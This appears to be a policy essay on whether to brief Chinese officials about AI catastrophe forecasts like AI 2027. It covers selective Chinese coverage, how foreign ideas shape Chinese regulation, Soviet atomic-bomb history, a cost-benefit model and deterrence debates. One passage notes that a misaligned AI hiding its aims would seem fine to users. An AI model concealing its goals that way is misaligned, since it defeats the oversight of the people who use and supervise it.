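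Other writers keep a topic but remove the reference to China. Amodei wrote about the Chinese government, but 硅星GenAI wrote about the misuse of AI for "seizing power" in general. Wall Street News (华尔街见闻), a financial news provider, published a nearly complete translation of the same essay but omitted the paragraph that singled out the CCP as a threat. That version is probably the most misleading to careful readers, because they have good reason to think it is complete.

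The cuts can also remove the warning itself. An account on the video site Bilibili posted 46 minutes of Patel's three-hour interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander, with Chinese subtitles. The excerpt covers the forecasts and the debate over an intelligence explosion, then stops before the sections on the race with China and on misalignment. A viewer would hear that AI progress could become extremely fast but hear almost nothing about losing control. A safety-minded author should worry more about this kind of cut than about a missing paragraph on the CCP.

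The most faithful short retelling in the LessWrong study was the Juejin post with 24 views. The post, labeled "A Science Fiction Article", covered the race, the theft, Taiwan and both endings.

Chinese users also invent foreign texts. The Straits Times' *When China laughs at the US' AI boom* (2026) describes a spoof Associated Press report that circulated on WeChat after the American midterm elections in November 2026. In the spoof, the Democrats called for an AI crackdown in the stiff official prose of the Chinese Communist Party. The joke was easy to spot, but an author worried about distortion has to allow for made-up versions as well as shortened ones.

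### Who decides on the cuts

Both studies give self-censorship as the most likely cause. Chinese writers can lose an account, or worse, for a post that offends the authorities, and because they don't know exactly what is forbidden, they avoid anything close to it. Writers seldom admit this in public, but Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, did so in September 2026. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a viral post in which Liu wondered whether AI might lead to communism, began to describe it, and stopped because he feared censors would block the post. Liu was discussing his own ideas rather than a foreign essay, but he showed the same habit of self-censorship.

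Editorial taste explains some of the rest. AI Era and similar accounts write for people who want to know what the technology will do next, and geopolitics may interest those readers less. "Superintelligence Strategy", which is mostly about deterrence between states, drew six articles. "Situational Awareness" drew 13, some of them a year after it came out, when Aschenbrenner's hedge fund was making money. Both patterns could have arisen without censorship, although deterrence is also a sensitive subject.

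There is little sign of state instruction in these cases. A directive would probably have produced similar cuts everywhere, but one outlet removed a paragraph, another removed a whole storyline, and Zhihu users argued about all of it. The original essays also stayed online. The LessWrong study notes, however, that Chinese censors concentrate on material that could mobilize many people, so they may have left *AI 2027* alone because few people seemed to care. Instructions to editors are also rarely public. The study suggests watching for three changes that would suggest the leadership is more worried: systematic blocking of foreign AGI forecasts, tighter and more uniform domestic discussion, and an official line on the subject.

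### Chinese coverage of the Sanders panel

Readers receive a text differently when Chinese experts help deliver its message. On April 29, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a livestreamed panel at the US Capitol on existential risk from AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Two Chinese scholars joined online. Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, said there was no scientific evidence that anyone could keep superintelligence safe and no practical way to do so. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who also signed the 2023 paper on extinction risk, wanted to drop the "inaccurate narrative" of a US-China race, as Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) reported.

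AI Frontiers found that several Chinese sites carried a prominent commentary on the event. The commentary stressed Sanders's fears for humanity and his interest in a treaty like the Cold War nuclear agreements. A week later, Xue's own institute, Tsinghua I-AIIG, published an account in English, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), which reported the speakers' view that uncontrollable AI is a plausible outcome rather than distant science fiction.

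That account was selective too. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, which includes a transcript, mentions that a Washington Post editorial called Sanders's approach dangerous and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saw the real threat as any country other than the United States setting the global standard. The institute left out this criticism, along with Xue's admission that China's system for regulating AI "still has weaknesses and problems here and there". A reader would conclude that American and Chinese experts agree about the danger, as those on the panel did, but would not learn how much of Washington disliked the event.

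Unlike *AI 2027*, the Sanders panel had no Chinese villain to remove, and Chinese institutions had a reason to publicize it because their own people were speaking. Xue and Zeng also have access that a WeChat account lacks. They served together on the committee that drew up China's AI governance principles.

### How foreign ideas enter Chinese regulation

*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) gives the fullest account of what happens next. Sheehan traced the terms and requirements of two regulations, on recommendation algorithms (2021) and AI-generated media (2022), to find out who had introduced them. He argues that Xi and other top leaders set the direction, while mid-level officials designed the rules using ideas from academics, journalists and company researchers who followed foreign debates closely.

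The internet regulator depends on outside experts because its technical and legal expertise is limited. It may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation, and it asks some of them to draft parts of the text. An academic who has read a foreign proposal can therefore bring it straight into the drafting.

Sheehan's cases vary in how well they establish foreign influence. The clearest case is deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and recordings made with AI. Almost every early article on them in Chinese state media cited American research, beginning with a 2018 piece about a Pentagon project to detect fake videos. This research helped Chinese writers explain the problem, but it became urgent when a Chinese user put one actress's face on another in a television clip and the video went viral. The first legal response followed in 2019, when lawmakers amended the civil code to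 ban the use of technology to fake a person's likeness.

In May 2020, the in-house think tank of Tencent, which owns WeChat, published a report that surveyed American and European proposals, argued that "deepfake" was a loaded word, and suggested "deep synthesis" (深度合成) instead. The phrase had never appeared in Chinese state media, but by January 2022 it was the title of the draft regulation. Sheehan could not establish whether Tencent lobbied for the term or regulators adopted it on their own. The broader term may have hurt Tencent, since the final rules covered much more than faked faces, including AI-generated text.

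Journalists had the most direct effect. In September 2020 the magazine Renwu described how delivery apps' algorithms pushed couriers to run red lights. The article relied on Chinese sociologists, who had built on American scholarship about algorithms. It caused a public outcry, and the 2021 regulation required companies to protect workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. Advisers who helped draft the regulation told Sheehan that the article was the reason for this requirement. Their firsthand account is stronger evidence of influence than a resemblance between two texts.

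The last case shows why resemblance is weak evidence of influence. China requires companies to file details of certain algorithms in a government registry. During the drafting, one expert pointed the regulator to New York City's public directory of the algorithms its agencies use, and the two lists look alike. But a Chinese legal scholar had called for a registry in 2016, and China has long required companies to register many other things. If the regulator did borrow the idea, it changed the purpose from helping citizens monitor their government to mainly helping the government monitor companies.

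AI Frontiers draws on Sheehan to suggest that writers at outlets such as AI Era may influence policymakers. That is possible, but it goes beyond his cases, which involved harms that had already reached the Chinese public and regulators who were already looking for a remedy. A forecast of runaway AI meets neither condition, at least until there is an accident. The cases also took between a few months and several years, and the longer end of that range may be too slow for an author who expects superintelligence in 2028.

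The academic route can be quick when a scholar reads English and bypasses the popular media. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, wrote in a blog post that AGI was approaching and that its risks required immediate action. By early September Xiao Qian, the deputy director of a security research center at Tsinghua, had quoted him in the American magazine *Foreign Policy*, and her center had posted the article in Chinese. She cited his warning and recent remarks about AGI by the heads of DeepSeek and another Chinese AI company as evidence that the two countries' views on safety were converging.

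### What view counts don't show

Neither media study identifies an official who read *AI 2027*, and a million views don't show whether anyone at the internet regulator saw it. Similar ideas in official documents don't prove that officials read it either. TC260's 2026 framework warns about self-improving AI, but Gao Wen had written about the same danger in 2021, four years before *AI 2027*, so the framework's drafters could have drawn on Chinese sources. Better evidence would be a citation, a distinctive phrase that can be traced to one text, or the kind of testimony that Sheehan got from drafters.

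Chinese officials noticed one English essay, Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown. The Global Times attacked it within two days, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry also commented. The essay's requests for chip controls fall within that ministry's work.

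Eight months earlier, AI Era had called the same man "gentle and elegant" while summarizing an essay that described the CCP as an existential threat. The softened coverage evidently did not protect him for long. Officials look first at what a Western author writes about China, even though popular summaries tend to leave it out.

An author who publishes such a scenario in English is therefore already addressing Chinese readers, but has no say over what a Chinese editor will cut. It is safest to assume that some readers will see only the technical forecast and others only the passages about their government, so the author should be willing to defend each part on its own. A briefer, unlike the author, can ask the people in the room what they have read, and in which version, before explaining anything.

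## Test the claim that China will learn anyway

People who see little harm in briefing Chinese officials often argue that China will find out anyway. They reason that very rapid AI progress leaves traces outside the company that achieves it, and that China is a capable rival that watches for such traces. If both premises are true, withholding a briefing would delay China's discovery only a little. A member of the AI 2027 team relied on this reasoning when guessing that leaving the CCP uninformed was more dangerous than informing it.

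But officials can learn what American AI can do without learning that its developers could lose control of it. Knowing only what it can do gives them a reason to race, so it matters what they can learn from each trace.

### What outsiders can see

Company statements are the easiest trace to find. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that urges Washington to tighten chip controls on China, predicts that AI will soon be able to alter the balance of power among nations. It adds that AI increasingly helps develop new models, and it proposes a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. Anyone in Beijing can read it. The paper also warns that a close race would push companies to neglect safety, but its remedy is a bigger American lead, which gives a Chinese official an obvious reason to discount the warning.

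Anyone who uses a released model can see what it can do. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the output of American models and copy their abilities, a practice called distillation. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants the government to stop them, so the accusation needs independent support. If it is true, Chinese engineers know the American models very well.

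Restricting access to a model only partly hides what it can do. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, yet with its help Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was sharpening swords while the other side had mounted "a fully automatic Gatling gun".

That analyst had learned about AI's capabilities. Users learn less about its dangers because, although they notice some misbehavior, a system that hid its aims well would seem fine to them.

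A model that a company keeps to itself leaves fewer traces. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the companies plan to automate AI research before other kinds of work, and that he expects the outside world to look much the same when their internal AI becomes superintelligent. This fits poorly with his team's claim that progress would be too slow to escape the CCP's notice. Chinese officials who waited to see AI replace lawyers would learn very late how far it had advanced.

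Published research used to fill some of that gap. According to Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness (2024), AI researchers published nearly everything until a couple of years earlier, when the leading companies stopped sharing their advances. Companies have less commercial reason to hide papers on safety, which describe the dangers, than papers on methods, which show how to build more capable systems, unless the safety work embarrasses them.

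Chinese policymakers can learn from a data center how much a company is investing in AI, but not what its model can do or whether anyone can control it. Kokotajlo estimates that the computing power companies use for training grows about threefold a year. Companies have to persuade investors to fund that growth, which is hard to do in secret. Some Chinese companies even use such data centers themselves. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centers.

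Researchers who change jobs take both kinds of knowledge with them, because they remember what worried their former colleagues as well as what worked. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets. He also wrote that, according to friends, ByteDance had emailed nearly everyone credited on Google's Gemini paper to offer them senior jobs. The story is secondhand and dates from 2024, but hiring is an ordinary and legal way for knowledge to spread.

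China could in principle learn everything through espionage. Aschenbrenner describes the indictment of a Chinese employee of Google, who allegedly pasted AI code into a notes app, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to his own account. Security experts at AI companies have told Kokotajlo that China has probably penetrated their employers already. He gave no count of actual thefts, and it is these experts' job to worry about theft, but he says he believes them because the companies have decided that strict internal secrecy would slow their work too much.

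But spies tend to bring back what their governments ask for. In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought the CCP did not yet believe in AGI strongly enough to make its greatest efforts, and expected it to spend billions of dollars on infiltration once it did. If he is right, espionage is more a result of alarm about AGI than a cause of it. A government that wants the best model will ask for weights and code, and its spies may never look for a memo explaining why the developers no longer trust the model.

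Capability can therefore get out by any of these routes. Evidence of danger depends mostly on safety papers, reported incidents and people who talk.

### How Moscow learned about the bomb

The Soviet atomic program is a good test of the argument. The Soviet government was closed and suspicious, and it watched the United States closely. Historians can now compare what it knew with what it did.

In the popular version of the story, Georgy Flerov, a physicist serving in the Red Army, noticed in 1942 that articles on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that powers an atomic bomb, had disappeared from foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a brief anniversary article, goes almost straight from the letter to Flerov's recall from the front the following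 year.

Flerov did write the letter, in April 1942, and his inference was correct. But a 1995 review of the historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books notes that Flerov had already failed to convince his colleagues and government officials, and calls it doubtful that the letter alone would have changed anything. The silence was also fairly public. TIME reported that American scientific publications had adopted "voluntary censorship", and that The Physical Review had so little to print that it came out once a month instead of twice.

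Soviet scientists also had earlier sources. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), summarizing Holloway, traces their awareness of American and German progress to a 1940 New York Times article. They were also doing their own research. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway says Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton used a paper published in Britain to calculate that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of fissile material. The German invasion in June 1941 stopped their work before they could publish. Gao Wen's early paper on self-improving AI is a Chinese counterpart to this research.

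Then the spies delivered far better evidence. In July 1941 Britain's MAUD committee, a group of six physicists, reported that a bomb was possible with 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium. A Soviet agent passed on the report, which reached Moscow in October, but nobody acted on it. German troops were approaching the city, and Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, thought the material from his British agents was so good that it might be a trap. In September 1942, after receiving separate intelligence about German research, Stalin ordered a project to find out whether a bomb was possible. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who took charge of it, first saw the MAUD report that autumn and judged that very good physicists had written it.

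Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb geographies* credits secret reports with overturning the Soviet belief that a nuclear weapon was a distant prospect. The credit is fair, but the change took about a year, and a report had to reach someone who understood the physics.

Even then the project stayed small. In a September 1944 letter published by the Wilson Center, Kurchatov was still pleading with Beria for more support. Holloway estimates that about 1,000 people, perhaps fewer, worked on the project in early 1945. According to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, Stalin made it a high priority only after Hiroshima, and set up a special committee on August 20, 1945. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were involved. Moscow had received good evidence that a bomb was feasible almost four years before it started a crash program.

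The hydrogen bomb followed a similar course. Soviet physicists recommended going ahead in the summer of 1949, but Beria was busy with the first atomic test and did nothing. Truman announced at the end of January 1950 that the United States would build one, and Stalin signed the Soviet decrees within about four weeks.

Both times, Soviet leaders had the technical information well before a public American act persuaded them to use it. Two decisions by one dictator are weak evidence for a general rule, but they suggest that officials in Beijing might file a briefing without acting on it, and that an event such as the release of Mythos could influence the leadership more than any document.

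When Truman mentioned a new weapon of unusual destructive force at the Potsdam conference in July 1945, Stalin hardly reacted, which seems to show that there was nothing left to tell him. Truman recalled him saying he hoped the Americans would use it against Japan. The British foreign secretary heard only a thank-you, and Stalin's interpreter said he just nodded.

According to Holloway, Stalin knew about the American bomb project, and Soviet agents had reported a date for the test, though they were several days off. But Holloway has seen no document showing that Stalin knew of the plan to bomb Japan, and he believes Hiroshima came as a shock. Stalin then attacked Japan two days earlier than planned because he feared the war would end before he could join it. He had known about the project for years without fully understanding what the bomb would mean for him.

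Spying can also spread mistakes. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium weapon, and the first Soviet bomb followed that design. He also passed on early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb. *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (Holloway, 1996) reports that Soviet scientists worked until early 1954 on an unworkable design of that type.

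The record of American intelligence on the Soviet nuclear program counts against the claim that China will learn anyway. The United States had strong reasons to watch the program and good scientists to interpret what it saw. Yet it knew very little about Soviet progress toward an atomic bomb in the late 1940s and, according to Holloway, had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb program before the first test in August 1953. China has an easier task today because American AI companies advertise what they are building, but that task would become harder if the leading companies adopted the military-style security that Aschenbrenner wants.

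### What secrecy achieved

*Scientists with a secret*, Weart's 1976 history based on the participants' papers and interviews, describes how some physicists tried to keep rivals from learning from their fission research. In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, saw that fission might make a bomb possible and asked physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on it. Several leading scientists in Britain and America agreed, some reluctantly, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. Joliot disliked secrecy, doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and needed credit for his discoveries to raise money.

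That April, Joliot's team published an estimate of how many neutrons a uranium atom releases when it splits, which determines whether a chain reaction can keep going. Scientists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, read it and alerted their governments, and official research programs followed.

The French had accepted a version of the argument that others would learn anyway, assuming that laboratories everywhere were working on the problem. Weart found that when the French began publishing, only one other group had been doing a similar experiment. That group, at Columbia University, where Szilard worked with Enrico Fermi, had been willing to delay publication. Experts can overestimate how soon others will find something out, and publishing on that assumption can make it come true.

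Szilard did better in 1940. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson discovered that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use graphite, a form of carbon, to sustain a chain reaction. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but agreed after a senior colleague asked too. German scientists later made their own measurement, got it wrong and gave up on carbon. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough.

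Aschenbrenner retells this story in Situational Awareness to argue that AI companies should guard their methods and model weights. He writes that the wrong turn doomed the German bomb effort. Weart says more cautiously that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Secrecy helped, but it probably wasn't decisive by itself. In Holloway's account, the bomb effort also failed because the Germans never worked out how little uranium a bomb needed, and because Werner Heisenberg, their leading physicist, named a very small sum when the armaments minister asked how much money he wanted.

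The censorship that kept the graphite result from the Germans also left a gap in the published research. Flerov noticed the missing papers, which showed that the Americans were hiding something.

That limits what Szilard's example can prove about briefing China. A catastrophic-risk scenario is an argument, usually one already published, and contains no equivalent of the graphite result. Keeping training methods secret could slow Chinese companies down, but keeping quiet about loss of control would accomplish much less, because Chinese officials have already written about it. Aschenbrenner's conduct fits this distinction, since he wanted the methods kept secret but argued publicly that superintelligence would be decisive in military competition.

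Szilard had pressed hardest for secrecy, but after the war he wanted to write to Stalin, as a private citizen, about worsening US-Soviet relations. He could not get permission under the Logan Act, a 1799 law against unauthorized dealings with foreign governments, so he published the letter as an article.

### What a briefing adds

Even if China is very likely to learn anyway, a briefing can change how officials react to what they learn. A simple model shows why this matters, though its numbers are illustrative and nobody has measured them.

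- *p* is the chance that officials would learn of the scenario without a briefing.
- *r* is the chance that officials who learn only from the briefing respond with caution. Otherwise they accelerate.
- *B* is the benefit of caution, and *C* is the cost of acceleration.
- *d* is the rise in the chance of caution that the briefing causes among officials who would have learned anyway.

Net value of briefing = (1 − *p*)[*rB* − (1 − *r*)*C*] + *p* × *d*(*B* + *C*)

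The first part covers officials who would otherwise have remained unaware, so it counts their whole reaction, good or bad, as an effect of the briefing. The second part covers officials who would have learned anyway, so it counts only how the briefing changes their reaction. Each change from acceleration to caution is worth *B* + *C*, because it gains the benefit and avoids the cost.

Suppose that *r* is 0.4, so officials who learn only from the briefing are somewhat more likely to accelerate than to be cautious. Suppose also that *B* and *C* are both 1.

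| Assumption | *p* | *d* | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials will probably learn anyway, and the briefing helps | 0.8 | 0.1 | +0.12 |
| Even odds that they learn anyway | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| They probably won't learn otherwise | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.12 |
| They will probably learn anyway, and the briefing changes nothing for those who would | 0.8 | 0 | −0.04 |
| They will probably learn anyway, and they take the briefing for manipulation | 0.8 | −0.05 | −0.12 |

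Inevitability justifies a briefing only if the briefing also improves what officials learn. In the first three rows, the value rises as learning becomes more likely, but that result depends on the briefing improving how officials react. When *d* is zero, raising *p* shrinks the loss toward zero but never turns it into a gain. At *p* = 1 the first part disappears, and the briefing is worth exactly 2*d*.

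A small improvement can be enough to justify the briefing. At *p* = 0.8, the briefing breaks even when *d* is 0.025, or one extra cautious response among every 40 officials who would have learned anyway. The case is weaker if acceleration does more harm. Raising *C* from 1 to 3 lowers the value in the first row from +0.12 to +0.04.

Someone who expects most newly informed officials to be cautious should instead treat the likelihood that China will learn anyway as a reason not to bother with the briefing, because it lowers the briefing's value. With *r* at 0.6 and *d* at zero, the briefing is worth +0.16 when *p* is 0.2 but only +0.04 when *p* is 0.8.

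In the model, officials either know or don't know, but many may know about AI's capabilities and little about its dangers. A briefing could help these officials most, because it would supply evidence that public traces mostly leave out. It would do much less for someone who helped draft TC260's framework. The model also assumes that everyone responds with either caution or acceleration, but a real government could do both in different ministries.

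History offers little evidence about *d*, but Potsdam is a useful case because Stalin already knew most of what Truman could have told him. The Interim Committee, which advised Truman on the bomb, had recommended telling Stalin about it and discussing how to manage it after the war. The physicist Niels Bohr hoped such openness would lead both countries to treat the weapon as a common threat. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that he once shared Bohr's view but no longer does, because Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway. He still thinks a franker statement from Truman would have been better and might have reduced some of the lasting mistrust.

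That would be a small positive *d*. But Holloway also said that if Truman had disclosed the project but refused to give details, Stalin would probably have taken it as a threat. The same message could make *d* negative, depending on what Stalin believed about Truman's motive. Chinese officials' response to Amodei's September 2026 essay shows this risk is real.

### What an extra year is worth

Even if China is certain to learn eventually, learning a year earlier can matter. The model should therefore include another term, *p* × *T*, where *T* is the value to the world of China learning a year earlier. A *T* of −0.15 would cancel the gain of +0.12 in the table's first row.

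The harm could be large if China spent the year racing. Anthropic puts the American lead in AI at several months or more, but says such estimates are uncertain. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety work, while one or two months would leave none. If an alarmed Beijing started a crash program early and gained even half a year, it could erase most of the present lead.

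But an earlier start helps a racing country only if a lack of knowledge is holding it back. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get uranium, and Kurchatov believed that finding 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany saved a year on his first reactor. China is similarly short of advanced chips. Anthropic cites an analysis that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic has an interest in showing that chip controls work, but if those figures are roughly right, an alarmed Chinese government could not quickly produce the missing chips. It could turn to more smuggling and theft, or concentrate its existing chips in one project.

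*T* could also be positive, because an extra year would give both governments more time to negotiate. Washington and Moscow wasted such time after Hiroshima. Holloway found that they held no substantive talks about the bomb before United Nations negotiations opened in June 1946, and only arranged those negotiations. Anyone who counts an earlier start as a benefit should be able to say which talks or joint research would fill the extra year, and whether Washington would take part.

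## Weigh the risks of briefing

If Chinese officials learned of the danger a year early, they might use that year to prepare for it or to build advanced AI faster. The second possibility is the most common objection to briefing them. Other critics fear that officials would attack American AI projects, dismiss the warning as a trick, or turn on Chinese researchers who agree with it. Some object to working with the party-state at all.

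### Would officials speed up?

RAND, an American think tank that does much of its work for the US government, has modeled the race to AGI as a choice between accelerating and holding back. Each state weighs the benefit it expects from building AGI first against the risk it expects to run. Reading a scenario like *AI 2027* could raise both estimates. The fear is that it would raise the expected benefit more, because people who spend their careers on national power will immediately understand a decisive advantage, while understanding the danger requires following a technical argument about how companies train AI.

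Chinese officials might choose to race even if a briefing fully convinced them of the danger. Suppose an official puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent if only American companies race, and at 24 percent if China races too. Holding back would lower the risk by four percentage points, but it would leave China under American dominance in the 80 percent of cases without a catastrophe. The figures are invented, but any country that slows down alone gives up its chance of winning and removes only its own share of the danger. To hold back, the official would need a reason to expect the United States to slow down too, which a clearer explanation of the danger wouldn't provide.

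### What AlphaGo shows

The usual test case is AlphaGo, a program that DeepMind, a Google subsidiary, built to play the board game Go. In March 2016 it beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one, and according to the Asia Society the match drew more than 280 million viewers in China. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the world's best player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. On July 20 the State Council issued its New Generation AI Development Plan, which set goals for 2020 and 2025 and aimed to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030.

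People often call this China's Sputnik moment, after the satellite the Soviets launched in 1957. The Council on Foreign Relations explains that Sputnik scared Americans into action because it showed them both that they were behind in rocketry and that rocketry was critical. A Chinese official could likewise learn from *AI 2027* that China is behind in AI and that AI is critical.

In *AI Superpowers*, the investor Kai-Fu Lee points out that the plan came less than two months after Ke Jie's last game. The defeat could hardly have prompted the plan, because officials would have needed longer to conceive, draft and agree on something so broad, but it may have made them more ambitious. According to a New York Times report relayed by Quartz, two unnamed professors who had advised Beijing on AI said the Go defeats contributed to the plan's ambitions.

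The Lee Sedol match came 16 months before the plan, so it could have prompted the drafting. But Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, who translated the whole plan, do not say in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) when drafting began. Officials may have started before either match.

Chinese officials also had reasons besides AlphaGo to write the national AI plan. Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets, according to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018). Paul Triolo and Graham Webster, two of the plan's translators, thought the science ministry was behind it. The ministry was losing influence, and the plan tied AI to nearly every other notable science program. If they are right, AlphaGo gave the ministry a good argument for something it already wanted. A briefing could give a similar argument to any agency that wants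 a larger budget.

The resulting plan was also less like the space race than the comparison suggests. Rogier Creemers, another of the translators, wrote that it was "not a moonshot", because it listed many goals but gave little detail on how to reach them beyond spending money. The goals included cheaper healthcare for an aging population and better traffic in big cities. Some were military, and the plan called for civilian and military institutions to share their advances. *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) had described the Chinese military's interest in AI warfare six weeks before the plan came out. The plan also called for laws, ethical norms and safety supervision. Yet when ChatGPT appeared five years later, Chinese leaders found they had fallen behind.

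AlphaGo therefore gives some support to the fear of acceleration. Chinese officials saw that a foreign company was ahead in an important technology and responded, at least in part, by spending more on it. But AlphaGo came with no warning of catastrophe, so it can't show how officials would respond to such a warning. It was also a public humiliation in a game that people in China have played for thousands of years, and a private meeting is unlikely to have a similar effect.

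### How much faster could China go?

China's shortage of advanced chips would limit what an alarmed Chinese government could do. Anthropic expects the shortage to last because China has no access to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method for printing the finest circuits. China also can't mass-produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. According to a study Anthropic cites, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its export controls.

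Beijing could get around part of the chip shortage. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Chinese companies can also use restricted chips in foreign data centers, because US export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close that gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill as of May, according to Anthropic. Both routes could grow if the Chinese state put money and intelligence services behind them.

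The government could also pool the chips China already has, as it does in *AI 2027*. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation by the AI news outlet Transformer, reports no concerted move to do so and says any serious state effort to build AGI would require it. The government could provide more money too. Zhipu AI, one of the leading Chinese developers, has raised around $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

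The easiest way to speed up AI development is to drop safety requirements, which takes no chips. Singer and Sheehan's history of Chinese AI policy suggests that leaders loosen the rules when China looks weak. Chip limits make a briefing unlikely to put China in the lead, but it could still make Chinese development more careless.

### Would officials attack?

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in issue 430 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that most people would immediately say policymakers should know about powerful AI, but that this answer isn't "ironclad" (Clark, 2025). He had been reading a RAND study of preventive attack, the use of force now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

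The study lists four things that affect the decision: what kind of shift in power leaders expect, how well force would work, what they would lose by using it, and whether they think conflict with the rival is coming anyway. Leaders are most likely to use force when they expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect the shift to be fast and to give whoever is first a lasting advantage. An official who accepted *AI 2027* in full would believe all of this.

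Even so, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), an early version of the study, rates the probability of war as low in absolute terms. It also finds an attack more likely when a state wants to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than when it wants to prevent a rival from gaining one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions. These conclusions come from reasoning through three scenarios, because there is no historical record of AGI races.

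If the United States gets to AGI first, it will have a monopoly to preserve. On this analysis, a briefed China is more likely to be attacked than to start a war. The United States might attack if the briefing led China to speed up its AI development and Washington noticed.

Short of war, a government could sabotage a rival's project at much less risk. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state can't tolerate a rival's bid for superintelligence, because the state loses if the rival keeps control of the system and may not survive if the rival loses control. It predicts that states will therefore spy on rivals' projects and, if necessary, disrupt them, starting with covert sabotage and escalating to open cyberattacks and then physical strikes. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (Delaney) lists data centers, computing equipment and power supplies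 among the targets.

Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Neither side should try for dominance if it knows that the other is watching and ready to sabotage the attempt. By their argument, a well-informed Beijing makes the world safer, and a briefing could help the two sides agree on what would provoke sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) go further in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, saying we should assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to all this as American ones, but they give no evidence from China. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports on official thinking in China agree that experts there see the competition as gradual and do not expect a moment of strategic defeat. The public record fits his description better, which makes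 the risk of briefing larger.

Mazarr also doubts that the threats would deter anyone. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that neither would know when to act, because superintelligence will arrive in many small steps. He and two colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) similarly argues that states can't reliably see how far a rival has come. Peter Wildeford is also skeptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. He and Delaney have questioned whether either country could get decisively ahead, because the two are probably only months apart.

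Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. They think automated AI research would need months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give a rival time to react. They also point out that vague threats can deter. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no one has taken the grid down. Their first answer is fair, but it doesn't help a briefer much. If the race makes leaders inclined to attack, persuading another government that the race is real adds to the danger.

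The two camps also disagree about protecting data centers. RAND's study recommends dispersing and hardening them so that an attack takes more resources and achieves less. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid any hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

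If states can't see each other's progress well, a briefing may also serve as intelligence. Officials who can't check how close an American company is to superintelligence may rely on an American expert's forecast of when it will arrive. Kokotajlo has already revised his dates, and a government that acted on a date that was too early might sabotage a project that posed no immediate threat.

### Would officials believe it?

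Washington limits China's access to chips and then, through its companies and experts, warns that AI is too dangerous to rush. A Chinese official can easily suspect that the warning serves the same purpose as the limits.

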